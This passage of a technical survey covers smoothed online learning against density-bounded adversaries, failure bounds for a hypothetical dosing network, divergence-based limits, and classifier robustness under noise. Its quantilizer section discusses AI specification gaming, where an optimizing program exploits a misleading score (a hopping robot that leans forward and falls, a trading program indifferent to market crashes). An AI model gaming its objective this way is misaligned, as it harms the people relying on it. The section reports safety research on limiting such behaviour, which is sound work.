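Since $K$ appears only inside a logarithm, even extremely small noise helps. With $K = 2^{100}$, the adversary can aim at an interval far narrower than an atomic nucleus, but it can force at most 111 mistakes in 1,000 rounds. In *Online Learning* (2018, first published in 2011), Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari proved that exponentially small noise is also enough to make half-spaces, the higher-dimensional version of thresholds, learnable.

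### Hiding an adaptive draw among independent ones

The halving argument is special to thresholds, and it assumes that some threshold gets every label right. For other classes and arbitrary labels, the usual strategy starts by choosing a finite set of representative rules, so that each rule in the class has a stand-in that differs from it with probability at most $\varepsilon$ under the reference distribution. At most $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ representatives are needed. The learner then runs Hedge, a standard method that gives each representative a weight, lowers the weight whenever that representative errs, and follows one chosen at random according to the weights. Its regret is at most of order

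$$\sqrt{T\,d\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

plus the number of rounds in which the best rule and its stand-in disagree.

For a single fixed rule, the adversary hits the region of disagreement with probability at most $K\varepsilon$ per round. The difficulty is that the class may contain infinitely many rules and the best one is known only at the end, so all the regions must be controlled at once. The standard theory of VC dimension would do this if the draws were independent, but they aren't when the adversary reacts to earlier draws.

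Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, recover the independence with a coupling, which means generating two random processes together so that one can compare them draw by draw. Suppose that in some round the adversary chooses the uniform distribution on a set $S$ of reference probability $1/K$. (Every distribution it may choose is a mixture of uniform distributions on sets at least this large.) We can produce its draw as follows:

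1. Draw $k$ independent points from the reference distribution, ignoring $S$.
2. If any of them fall in $S$, pick one of those at random and present it as the adversary's point.
3. If none do, draw a fresh point from $S$.

The result is uniform on $S$ either way, so it has the same distribution as the adversary's own draw. The third step, a fresh draw, is needed with probability $(1 - 1/K)^k$, which is negligible when $k$ is $K$ times a modest logarithmic factor. With $K = 100$ and $T = 1000$, the proof uses about 6,900 points per round, and this probability is about $10^{-30}$.

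The adversary's choices affect which points we pick from the pool but have no influence on the pool itself. All $T$ adaptive draws are therefore almost certainly hidden among $kT$ independent ones. A region can't contain more of the adversary's points than it contains points of the pool, and because the pool is independent, the standard theory limits that number for every region at once. Taking $\varepsilon$ slightly above $d/(TK)$ keeps the number of disagreements small, and the regret is of order

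$$\sqrt{T\,d\,\ln(TK)}$$

up to smaller terms. For independent data the corresponding figure is $\sqrt{Td}$, so the adversary's freedom costs only a logarithmic factor.

This is close to the best possible. An adversary with cap $K$ can cut the interval from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal pieces and treat each piece as a single point, because the uniform distribution on a piece stays within the cap. It can then play the halving game on $K$ points. Haghtalab and colleagues extend this to every VC dimension $d$ up to $K$, with a lower bound of order $\sqrt{Td\log(K/d)}$.

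The coupling also works outside learning, though not always by itself. Suppose vectors with $n$ coordinates and length at most 1 arrive one at a time, and we must give each a plus or minus sign to keep every coordinate of the running total small. A free adversary can always send a vector at right angles to the current total. Either sign then makes the total longer, and its largest coordinate reaches order $\sqrt{T/n}$. Against a density-bounded adversary, Haghtalab and colleagues keep every coordinate below order $\log^2(TKn)$, but only if each distribution varies equally in all directions. Without that condition, an adversary with a density cap of $20n^2T^2$ can already force a coordinate as large as a free one can, because the vectors nearly at right angles to the total form a slab whose probability isn't very small.

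### The price of an unknown reference distribution

The learner has to know the reference distribution to choose representative rules. In the threshold game, the learner used this knowledge when it assumed that halving the gap's length would halve the adversary's chance of hitting it. If the reference distribution is not uniform, the learner can get the same bound by halving the gap's reference probability instead, but only if it knows the distribution.

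An example with thresholds shows how many more mistakes a learner can make when it doesn't know the reference distribution. We pick the threshold at random and list the first $M$ midpoints of a binary search for it. The reference distribution puts half its probability on 0, whose label is obvious, and spreads the other half evenly over these midpoints. In each round, the adversary presents the next midpoint with probability $K/(2M)$, the most that the cap allows, and otherwise presents 0 or an earlier midpoint. The learner has an even chance of mislabeling each new midpoint. Over $T$ rounds the adversary can present about $TK/(2M)$ new midpoints, so with $M = \sqrt{TK/2}$ it gets through nearly all of them and forces about $M/2$ mistakes. For $T = 1000$ and $K = 100$, that is around 110 mistakes, while a learner that knew the reference distribution would make fewer than 18.

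Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, proves the general version. For every $d$ there is a class of VC dimension $d$ on which any learner that doesn't know the base measure can suffer regret of order $\sqrt{TdK}$, unless that exceeds a fixed fraction of $T$. This holds even if one rule in the class gets every label right. His algorithm, R-Cover, matches the bound up to logarithmic factors for every class without knowing the base measure or $K$. It builds its representatives from the points it has already seen and keeps refining them.

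Knowing the reference distribution therefore replaces $K$ with $\ln(TK)$ under the square root in the regret bound. This matters most when each input consists of many numbers. Suppose the adversary picks 100 numbers between 0 and 1, and each then receives Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. For a single number, the best reference distribution gives $K = 1 + 0.4/\sigma = 5$. For all 100, it gives $K = 5^{100}$, or about $10^{70}$. Its logarithm is only 161, which is tolerable, but a regret bound containing $\sqrt{K}$ is useless. In this example, one can work out the reference distribution from the noise, but nobody has a formula for it when the inputs are photographs or sentences.

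### Learning with an ordinary optimizer

These bounds don't account for computing time. The number of representative rules grows exponentially with $d$, so running Hedge on all of them is often impossible. In practice, machine learning relies on optimizers that find a rule with few errors on a given data set, so theorists study what a learner can achieve with such an optimizer if the optimizer's own computing time isn't counted. Hazan and Koren showed that even this access isn't enough for efficient learning against a free adversary in general.

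An optimizer that finds the best rule for a given dataset is enough for online learning against a density-bounded adversary. In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Han and colleagues (2022) add a random number of invented examples to the past data before calling the optimizer. These examples are drawn from the known reference distribution and labeled at random. They stabilize the optimizer's choice of rule. Without them, one new label can change which rule it picks, and an adversary can then make the learner switch to each rule just as that rule is about to fail.

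A learner that doesn't know the reference distribution can't draw invented examples from it. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, October 2026) solved this problem by adding noise to the old examples instead. In each round, the algorithm draws a fresh Gaussian number for every past example, adds a random reward or penalty of that size for labeling the example "yes", and uses the optimizer to find the best rule. It works without knowledge of the reference distribution, $K$ or $T$.

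The table compares the bounds for $T$ = 100 million rounds, $d = 10$ and $K$ = 10,000. The last column leaves out constants and any logarithmic factors not shown.

| Reference distribution | Method | Order of regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Hedge on representatives (Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) | $\sqrt{Td\ln(TK)}$ | 0.17% |
| Known | One optimizer call per round (Haghtalab and colleagues, 2022) | $\sqrt{Td\sqrt{K}}$ | 0.32% |
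| Unknown | R-Cover (Blanchard) | $\sqrt{TdK}$ | 3.2% |
| Unknown | One optimizer call per round (Voitovych and colleagues) | $d\sqrt{TK}$ | 10% |

When the reference distribution is unknown, using an optimizer weakens the guarantee by at most a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. When the distribution is known, using an optimizer replaces a logarithm of $K$ in the bound with a square root. Haghtalab, Han and their coauthors prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable for algorithms with a running time below order $\sqrt{dK}$. In this example, $\sqrt{dK}$ is only about 300 steps, so a slower but still practical algorithm might do better.

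### Which restrictions on the adversary are enough

A density cap is one way to restrict an adversary. More generally, we can let it choose from a given list of distributions in every round. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) determines which lists still allow learning, meaning that the regret per round goes to zero. The answer depends on the rules as well as the list, because the adversary only benefits from inputs on which plausible rules disagree.

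Linear classifiers draw a flat boundary between yes and no, and projecting the data onto a line turns them into thresholds. Blanchard and Kpotufe show that linear classifiers can be learned under the adversary's list of distributions exactly when these thresholds can be learned for every direction of the line. For linear classifiers, an adversary that reacts to the learner can prevent learning only if one that fixes its distributions and labels in advance can too, though reacting may let it slow learning down. For some other classes, the reacting adversary can prevent learning where the other can't. Blanchard and Kpotufe also show that one algorithm can learn linear classifiers under every list that allows it, without knowing which list the adversary has.

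Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, prove that a list allows learning for every class with a finite VC dimension exactly when it satisfies a somewhat looser cap. There must be a reference distribution such that any event with very small probability under it is also improbable under every distribution on the list, but the cap need not be proportional to the reference probability. For example, the adversary might raise a probability $p$ as far as $\sqrt{p}$, which turns one in a million into one in a thousand.

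The proof that such a cap is necessary uses the halving game again. Without a cap, there are infinitely many separate regions, each of which the adversary can hit with some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. It can order the regions, treat them as points on a line, and halve forever, forcing mistakes in a fixed share of the rounds. This can happen even with ordinary Gaussian noise if the adversary may place its base input anywhere on the number line, because it can use points so far apart that they stay distinguishable despite the noise. Noise therefore limits the adversary in this game only if its base inputs stay within a bounded range.

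When the learner knows the list, its regret depends on how many separate regions the adversary can hit with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Under a density cap $K$ there are at most $K/\varepsilon$ such regions, since each must have reference probability at least $\varepsilon/K$. The regret bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, so again a large $K$ raises the bound only modestly when the reference distribution is known.

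Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, leave the adversary unrestricted and relax the definition of regret instead. They compare the learner with the best rule whose answers would stay the same if each point changed slightly. In the threshold game, the adversary's points soon lie within a millionth of the threshold. A rule that must withstand changes of 0.01 also gets nearly all of these points wrong, so the learner's mistakes there add little to its regret. For changes of size $\gamma$, the regret for thresholds is of order $\sqrt{T\log(1/\gamma)}$. The guarantee is useful if points near the boundary are rare or unimportant, but it is of little use if the adversary can keep presenting them.

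### Data that a simulator can imitate

Real data often come from a process that no reasonable density cap describes. For example, a drifting object's position depends strongly on where it was a moment ago, and with many coordinates $K$ becomes extremely large. But someone may have a good simulator of the process, as meteorologists do for the weather. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can run a simulator $N$ times before the real data arrive. Each run produces a complete simulated sequence of $T$ points.

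If the simulator is exact and some rule in the class labels everything correctly, the regret is at most of order $d\log T + dT/N$. With $N = T$ runs, this is as good as for independent data, no matter how the points depend on one another. An imperfect simulator adds a term of order

$$\frac{T}{\log_2(1 + N/T)}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the simulator's probabilities fit the real process. More runs reduce this term very slowly. For $T = 1000$ and $D = 1$, bringing it down to 100 takes about a million runs, and bringing it down to 10 takes about $10^{33}$. Voitovych, Shetty and their coauthors prove that this trade-off is essentially unavoidable.

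The learner can do much better if the simulator can continue any history, as a language model continues a text. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{dT(1+D)}$, and the learner needs only polynomial time and an optimizer. This holds even if every rule in the class makes some mistakes. Without such continuations, learning can be impossible in that case, even with an exact simulator and a class of VC dimension 1.

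Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues also construct one universal simulator that roughly imitates every process a computer can generate within a given polynomial time. A single algorithm can therefore learn under any of these processes, even if the process is unknown, though learning takes longer when the process is more complicated. The simulator can't efficiently continue a given history if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them.

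These simulator results all assume that the learner's predictions don't affect the process that generates the points, and that a fixed rule determines the labels. The first assumption holds for the weather, which doesn't respond to forecasts, but not for spam, because senders change their messages when a filter starts to catch them. A density-bounded adversary is allowed to react this way, as long as the distribution of its new messages stays within the density cap.

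## What would a smoothed failure limit promise for a learned system?

A regret bound allows a learner to make mistakes as long as it makes few in the long run. But a hospital that buys a finished system wants to know how likely it is to do serious harm. One way to state such a guarantee is to assume an adversary limited by chance, as smoothed analysis does, and bound the likelihood of failure instead of the running time.

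### Three specifications for one system

Suppose a neural network reads 100 measurements of a patient, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and recommends a dose of a drug. It fails if the dose exceeds the limit in a fixed medical table. Write $F$ for the set of records on which it fails, $P$ for the reference distribution and $Q$ for a distribution that an adversary picks. The hospital could ask for any of these promises:

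| | Worst-case | Average-case | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | No record leads to an overdose | An overdose has probability at most $p$ on a record from $P$ | An overdose has probability at most $q$ on a record from any $Q$ the adversary may pick |
| Condition | $F$ is empty | $P(F) \le p$ | $Q(F) \le q$ for every allowed $Q$ |
| Evidence | A proof that covers every record | Random tests on records from $P$ | Those tests, plus a reason to think real records obey the adversary's limit |

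The smoothed promise is undefined until the hospital specifies four things. The first is the reference distribution $P$, such as last year's patients, or the noise distribution if chance perturbs a base record. The second is the adversary's limit, for instance that no kind of patient becomes more than $K$ times as common as under $P$. The third is a definition of failure precise enough that someone could check a given case; "bad advice" is too vague. The fourth is the number of uses the promise covers.

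The "adversary" need not be a person. It could be a new clinic whose patients are older, or a laboratory that changes its equipment.

Depending on the reference distribution $P$, the promise can fail to cover some patients at all. If last year's patients included no pregnant women, the adversary can't present one under a cap of any size, because $K$ times zero is zero. The promise then holds no matter how badly the network performs on pregnant women. The hospital could mix some invented records of every kind into $P$, but it would have to test the network on those too.

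### From $p$ to $Kp$

For a density-bounded adversary, the smoothed promise follows from the average-case one in a single line. Let $r(x)$ be the number of times likelier a record $x$ is under $Q$ than under $P$. The cap means that $r(x) \le K$ everywhere, so

$$Q(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[r(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}\big] \le K\,P(F) \le Kp,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}$ is 1 if the network fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. Haghtalab and colleagues in fact define the cap by this inequality and require it of every event at once. If the network's answers are themselves random, its probability of failing on $x$ takes the place of the 1 or 0, and nothing else changes.

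A smoothed failure limit is attractive because nobody has to find the worst adversary to test it. Random tests on $P$ are enough, and about three million without a failure support $p = 10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence.

No proof can improve the bound without more information. If $P(F) = p$ and $Kp$ is at most 1, the adversary can present every failing record $K$ times as often as $P$ does, and the network then fails with probability exactly $Kp$.

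### The average over the worst cases

Failures differ in how much harm they do. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on record $x$, say the number of milligrams above the safe limit. To maximize the expected loss, the adversary gives the worst record as much probability as the cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. The resulting distribution contains only the worst $1/K$ of cases, each $K$ times as likely as before.

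For example, suppose ten equally likely records have losses of 0 (six times), 1, 2, 5 and 9, for an average of 1.7. With $K = 5$, no record may have a probability above 1/2, so the adversary puts probability 1/2 on each of the two records with the largest losses, and the expected loss is 7.

Financial analysts call this quantity conditional value at risk. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) defines it as the expected loss in the worst tail of the distribution, and *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) writes it as the maximum expected loss over all distributions within a density cap. The two definitions agree when the tail makes up a share $1/K$ of the cases. To see why no adversary can do better, pick any threshold $t$ and write $(\ell - t)_+$ for the part of the loss above it. Then

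$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; t + \mathbb{E}_Q[(\ell - t)_+] \;\le\; t + K\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell - t)_+].$$

The first step drops the cases below $t$, and the second uses the cap. In the example, $t = 5$ gives $5 + 5 \times 0.4 = 7$, which the adversary attains. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and failures are rare, the worst $1/K$ of cases includes every failure, so the average loss over those cases is $Kp$ again.

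A hospital with a million logged cases and $K = 1000$ could therefore estimate the smoothed loss by averaging the losses on its thousand worst cases. The other 999,000 are needed only to establish how rare those cases are. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* works with fixed probabilities, but the same quantity can guide training. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (2020) uses it, among related measures, to choose treatments that should still work when patients differ from those in the training data.

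### A thousand uses

Suppose the tests support $p = 10^{-6}$ and the hospital sets $K = 1000$. A single use then fails with probability at most $10^{-3}$, but a hospital uses such a network many times. For a thousand uses, the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of the separate failures, limits the probability of at least one failure to $1000 \times 10^{-3} = 1$. Every probability is at most 1, so this bound guarantees nothing.

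Multiplying the probabilities for each use gives a slightly better bound. Whatever has happened so far, the network gets through the next use with probability at least 0.999, so it gets through all thousand with probability at least $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. An adversary that aims at $F$ every time causes at least one failure with the remaining probability, about 63%. Watching earlier uses doesn't help the adversary, because the bound already assumes that it knows exactly where the network fails.

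Keeping the chance of any overdose in a thousand uses below 1% requires $p \le 10^{-8}$. Showing this would take about 300 million tests without a failure, or roughly 110 billion for a thousand uses a day over a year.

Smoothed running times don't have this problem. A thousand runs take at most a thousand times the smoothed complexity on average, and users can stop a run that takes too long. A limit on the expected number of failures, which here would be one in a thousand uses, is similarly useful if each failure is minor and someone can correct it, but it is of little use if a single failure is fatal.

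The cap must also hold for each use given everything that happened before, and this can fail even without an attacker. For example, a patient may come back every week with nearly the same record. After the first visit, the later records are almost entirely predictable, so their distribution is far more concentrated than any reasonable $K$ allows. If the network fails on that patient once, it will probably fail every week.

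### A hundred measurements

So far we have simply assumed that $K = 1000$. Suppose instead that we derive $K$ from noise. The adversary picks a base record, and chance then spreads each of the 100 measurements evenly over an interval of width 0.1. The reference distribution is uniform on the whole box. In each coordinate the density rises from 1 to 10, and the coordinates multiply, so

$$K = 10^{100}.$$

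With $p = 10^{-6}$, the bound $Kp$ is $10^{94}$. To promise a failure rate of $10^{-3}$, the hospital would need $p \le 10^{-103}$, which no amount of testing could establish. For a 224-by-224-pixel color picture, the same noise gives a $K$ with more than 150,000 digits.

Gaussian noise has the same difficulty, as the earlier example with a $K$ of about $10^{70}$ showed. *Generalization Bounds of Surrogate Policies for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2024) adds such noise to a learned model's output, and advises relying on the resulting bound mainly where the model's outputs are spread out without artificial noise.

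The huge $K$ partly reflects a real limit of uniform testing. Suppose the network fails everywhere in one small cube of side 0.1 and nowhere else. The cube fills $10^{-100}$ of the box, so uniform tests will almost certainly miss it. But if an adversary picks the record at the cube's center, the network fails every time, because the noise is too small to move the record out of the cube. Spielman and Teng made the same objection to average-case running times.

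Regret bounds remain useful for such values of $K$ because they depend on its logarithm. With a known reference distribution, a million rounds and a VC dimension of 10, the leading term of the bound by Haghtalab and colleagues is 1.4% per round for $K = 1000$ and 4.9% for $K = 10^{100}$, ignoring constants. The learner keeps changing in response to its mistakes, and in the game of thresholds about 332 mistakes are enough to offset a $K$ of $10^{100}$. A finished network, however, has a fixed region of failure that the adversary can hit repeatedly. Even if the network did keep learning, a promise about the first overdose would have to hold before the network had made 332 mistakes.

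One way to avoid this problem is to know which measurements the failures depend on. If only two of the 100, say weight and kidney function, determine whether the network fails, the adversary gains nothing from controlling the other 98. We can then calculate $K$ for those two alone, which gives 100 instead of $10^{100}$ and a failure rate of at most $10^{-4}$. Someone could check this dependence for a simple formula, but usually nobody knows which measurements determine the failures of a large neural network.

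Blanchard and Kpotufe relax the cap in a related way for online learning. One of their results applies the cap only to regions where two of the rules disagree, instead of to every event. For a fixed network, the only region that matters is $F$, so a cap on that region alone would assume what the hospital wants to establish.

### Looser limits on the adversary

A strict cap can also fail for reasons unrelated to dimension. If the noise and the reference distribution are both Gaussian with the same standard deviation but different centers, the ratio $r(x)$ grows without limit far from the centers, and no finite $K$ exists. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, mention this difficulty and add that in many high-dimensional settings $K$, even when finite, is too large to be meaningful. They limit an $f$-divergence instead,

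$$D_f(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[f(r(x))\big],$$

where $f$ is a convex function that penalizes large ratios. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has $f(r) = r\ln r$, and the $\chi^2$-divergence has $f(r) = r^2 - 1$. The adversary may now exceed any ratio, provided it does so rarely enough.

Block and Polyanskiy show that learners can still keep their regret low under such limits. The failure rate of a fixed system suffers much more. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, give a simple recipe for bounding it. Forget everything about the record except whether the network failed. Discarding information can't increase a divergence, so the failure rates $q$ under $Q$ and $p$ under $P$ must satisfy

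$$p\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right) + (1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right) \le D_f(Q\|P),$$

and we solve for the largest possible $q$. For the $\chi^2$-divergence, $q$ is at most $p + \sqrt{p(1-p)\,\chi^2}$.

The table applies these bounds to a network with $p = 10^{-6}$. An adversary with a cap of 1,000 has a $\chi^2$-divergence of at most 999 and a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, so every adversary allowed in the first row is also allowed in the third and fifth.

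| Limit on the adversary | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|
| Density cap of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Density cap of 1,000, with a total excess of 0.01% | 0.11% |
| $\chi^2$-divergence of at most 999 | 3.2% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most 1 | 9.5% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most 6.9 | 55% |

In the second row, the adversary may exceed the cap, but no event's probability may be more than 0.0001 above $K$ times its reference probability. Liu and colleagues prove that this excess is added to $Kp$. This is the most useful of the looser limits for a safety promise, because it allows a small violation whose effect is known.

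The Kullback-Leibler limit is close to useless for rare failures. An adversary with a divergence of $D$ can raise a failure probability of $p$ to roughly $D/\ln(1/p)$, which shrinks very slowly as $p$ falls. With $D = 1$, keeping the raised probability to 0.1% would require $p$ to be about $10^{-438}$. Such a limit makes sense for algorithms that almost never fail. *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015) uses one for finding communities in a network, where the algorithm's failure probability falls exponentially.

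Between these extremes lie the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order $\alpha > 1$ and punish large ratios more heavily as $\alpha$ grows. Rearranging an inequality in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) gives

$$Q(F) \le (Kp)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

if $\ln K$ is the divergence of order $\alpha$. With $Kp = 10^{-3}$, that is 3.2% for $\alpha = 2$ and 0.2% for $\alpha = 10$, and in the limit of infinite $\alpha$ it returns to the density cap's 0.1%.

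None of this solves the problem of dimension. Divergences of independent coordinates add instead of multiplying, so the noise on 100 measurements has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of $100\ln 10 \approx 230$, far less than $10^{100}$. That is still too large for a useful limit, because with $p = 10^{-6}$, a divergence of 13.8 is enough for an adversary to make the network fail every time.

### Quantilizers

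The same arithmetic appears in a proposal for limiting an AI system's actions instead of its inputs. A program that searches for the action with the highest score may find one that its designers forgot to penalize. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market without accounting for whether it causes a crash. The post introduces the quantilizer, an alternative that Jessica Taylor proposed and named while she was a researcher at the institute.

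A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and draws one at random from the best share $s$. Each action in that share becomes $1/s$ times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. If every action has a hidden harm of zero or more, the expected hidden harm is therefore at most $1/s$ times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for a quantilizer that uses the best tenth.

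This is the $Kp$ inequality with $K = 1/s$ and the base distribution as reference. The quantilizer chooses its distribution the same way as the adversary, but it maximizes the score instead of the expected loss. No other distribution within the cap has a higher average score, which is why Taylor could prove that quantilizing is optimal. But here the program enforces the cap, so $K$ is a setting rather than an assumption about the world.

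A similar cap applies to picking the best of $n$ random samples. The chosen action can fall in a dangerous region only if at least one sample does, so the probability that it does is at most $n$ times the probability for a single sample. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a generative model, under a suitable condition, as a natural way to build a quantilizer.

Suppose a trading program's visible profit is spread evenly between \$0 and \$100 per trade under the base distribution, while the hidden cost averages \$2. Copying the base earns \$48 on average. Drawing from the best share $s$ earns at least

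$$100 - 50s - \frac{2}{s}$$

dollars. That is \$75 for the best tenth and \$80 for the best fifth, the highest possible. For the best hundredth, the guarantee drops to a loss of about \$100.

These figures depend on knowing the hidden cost. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks how anyone would estimate it, or decide how much risk to accept. If the true average cost were \$20 instead of \$2, the quantilizer that draws from the best fifth could lose \$10 per trade, while copying the base would still earn \$30. A cost that comes from one disastrous trade in a million is especially hard to estimate from past trades. If those disastrous trades score highest, the quantilizer will make them more common.

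A low average cost isn't enough either if hidden gains can cancel hidden losses. Suppose half the actions in the base distribution do \$1,000 of unseen good and the other half do \$1,000 of unseen harm. The average is zero, but a quantilizer that happens to pick only from the harmful half does \$1,000 of harm each time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats unlimited effects as the appropriate assumption for a fully general, autonomous task, because an action can have complex consequences far into the future, but leaves the question open for narrower tasks.

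Repetition causes the same problem here as with the dosing network, and sometimes a worse one. A program that draws from the best tenth at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions $10^{20}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. This matters little if each step has its own separate cost, since the total still grows by at most a factor of 10, but it matters a lot if the harm comes from the combination of steps, as when 20 innocent-looking messages together reveal a password. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to long series of decisions but has to assume that the costs are independent. Drawing a whole plan from the best tenth of human plans would bring the limit back to a factor of 10, though the program could then do no better than a good human plan.

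Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to keep hopping and move ahead. The program that maximized the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizing program in all three tasks. The most selective quantilizer did much better at hopping than plain imitation of human demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

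One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the theorem's condition on hidden gains, so the experiments provide little evidence about the theorem. Carey's quantilizers also only approximated the distribution in the proof, because they were networks trained to copy the best demonstrations. A network that produces even one action no human would ever take has no finite $K$.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers are unlikely to be worth using as a safety measure, because they restrict a system's planning everywhere and so reduce its performance too much. The trading example suggests how this could happen. A very safe base distribution allows a small $s$ and a large gain, but when the base distribution is riskier, the best guarantee comes from staying close to what humans already do.

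### Who specifies systems this way

There seem to be few explicit proposals to give a learned system a smoothed failure limit. The closest is *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), which cites smoothed analysis as a forerunner. It considers a classifier's answer on an input acceptable if the answer is right for all but a small share $\rho$ of random small changes to that input. Training then aims to minimize the share of unacceptable inputs. The paper's reason for allowing some errors is that a few rare changes account for most of the difficulty of defending against every change.

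That specification has noise and a tolerance but no adversary who picks the base input. If 1% of pictures fail under every small change, the classifier still scores 99%, but anyone who can choose the picture will choose one that fails. A density cap would allow for an adversary but limit its choice. With $K = 10$, the adversary could raise the share of unacceptable pictures from 1% to at most 10%. The problem of dimension would remain, since the cap would apply to whole pictures.

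Researchers now use density-bounded adversaries in many areas. Blanchard and Kpotufe list work on robotics, auctions and privacy, and *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (2025) extends the model to learners whose decisions affect what they observe. But that paper's guarantees, like most in online learning, concern regret rather than the failure rate of a finished system.

Control engineers and operations researchers use a requirement closer in form to a smoothed failure limit. They often require a design to violate some limit, such as the maximum load on a power line, with probability at most $\varepsilon$. When they don't trust their probability distribution, they require this for every distribution in a surrounding set. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), for sets defined by $f$-divergences this is equivalent to keeping the original distribution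 and using a smaller $\varepsilon$. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) calls this stricter level a perturbed risk level. For a density cap, it is $\varepsilon/K$. Those engineers start from an explicit formula for the limit and can search for a design that meets the stricter level, whereas the buyer of a trained network can only test its answers.

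## How do trained networks fare under random noise and under attack?

Image classifiers are easy to test for robustness. A researcher changes a picture slightly and checks whether the classifier still labels it correctly. The meaning of the result depends on how the researcher chooses the picture and the change.

| | Random small change | Worst small change |
|---|---|---|
| Typical input | Noise accuracy: how often the label is right, averaged over test inputs and noise | Adversarial robustness: the share of test inputs that survive every allowed change |
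| Worst input | Smoothed guarantee: a limit on failures under noise that holds for every starting input | Full verification: a proof that covers every input and every allowed change |

Researchers usually take the starting pictures from a test set, so most of their results belong in the top row.

### Averages and the pictures they hide

The probabilistic robustness of a picture is the probability that the classifier still labels it correctly after a small random change. Papers usually report the average over a test set. This average includes random noise, but no adversary picks the pictures, so it is weaker than a smoothed guarantee.

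Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, defend averaging with the example of medical scans. A network might withstand every small change on 80% of scans but often fail under ordinary noise on the rest. They would prefer a network that classifies scans correctly after 95% of random changes overall, even if it withstands every small change on far fewer scans. That seems sensible for the hospital as a whole, but the remaining errors could all fall on the same few patients, and the average wouldn't show it.

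Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure with the same limitation. They add Gaussian noise to a network's numerical inputs and find the level that its mean squared error stays below in 95% of noise draws. The 95% refers to the noise, while the error is still an average over the data set. (They leave categories such as gender unchanged, because changing one would turn the record into a different case.)

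Robey and colleagues use a stricter criterion, which counts the proportion of test images that a network classifies correctly under at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of random changes. This measures how many images are fragile, but not how fragile the worst one is.

A smoothed guarantee for a classifier also needs a careful definition of failure. Wang and colleagues list three common definitions: the label changes, the new label differs from the original picture's true label, or the new label is wrong for the changed picture. If any change of label counts as failure, no useful smoothed guarantee is possible, because the adversary can start from a picture on the boundary between two labels, where noise changes the label about half the time. A useful guarantee must either exclude such pictures or count a failure only when the new label is wrong for the changed picture, and researchers seldom know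 that picture's true label. The dosing network avoids this problem because the medical table gives the correct limit for every record, including changed ones.

### Training on the worst random changes

The simplest way to prepare a network for noise is to add noise to its training pictures. Wang and colleagues found that making one new random change to each picture on every pass through the training set is often enough. One change gives a poor estimate for any single picture, but the errors average out over a large set, so training takes no longer than usual.

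That method minimizes the average loss, which can be low even if the network does badly on a few changes to each picture. Robey and colleagues wanted most changes to be harmless for each picture separately. Training directly on the number of failures doesn't work well, because a tiny adjustment to the network usually leaves that number the same, which makes it hard to tell which adjustments would help. In 2022 they therefore trained on the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of random changes, which is the conditional value at risk from the dosing example with $K = 1/\rho$. For each picture, the algorithm draws a batch of random changes and adjusts a threshold until about a share $\rho$ of the losses exceed it. It then adjusts the network to reduce the amount by which they exceed it.

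In effect, the network trains against a density-bounded adversary that can make any change to the picture up to $1/\rho$ times as likely as under the noise. When $\rho = 1$ the method is ordinary noise training, and as $\rho$ approaches zero it approaches training on the worst change. The number of draws limits how small $\rho$ can usefully be. With 20 draws and $\rho = 0.1$, the method averages the two highest losses, but with $\rho = 0.01$ it can use only the single highest.

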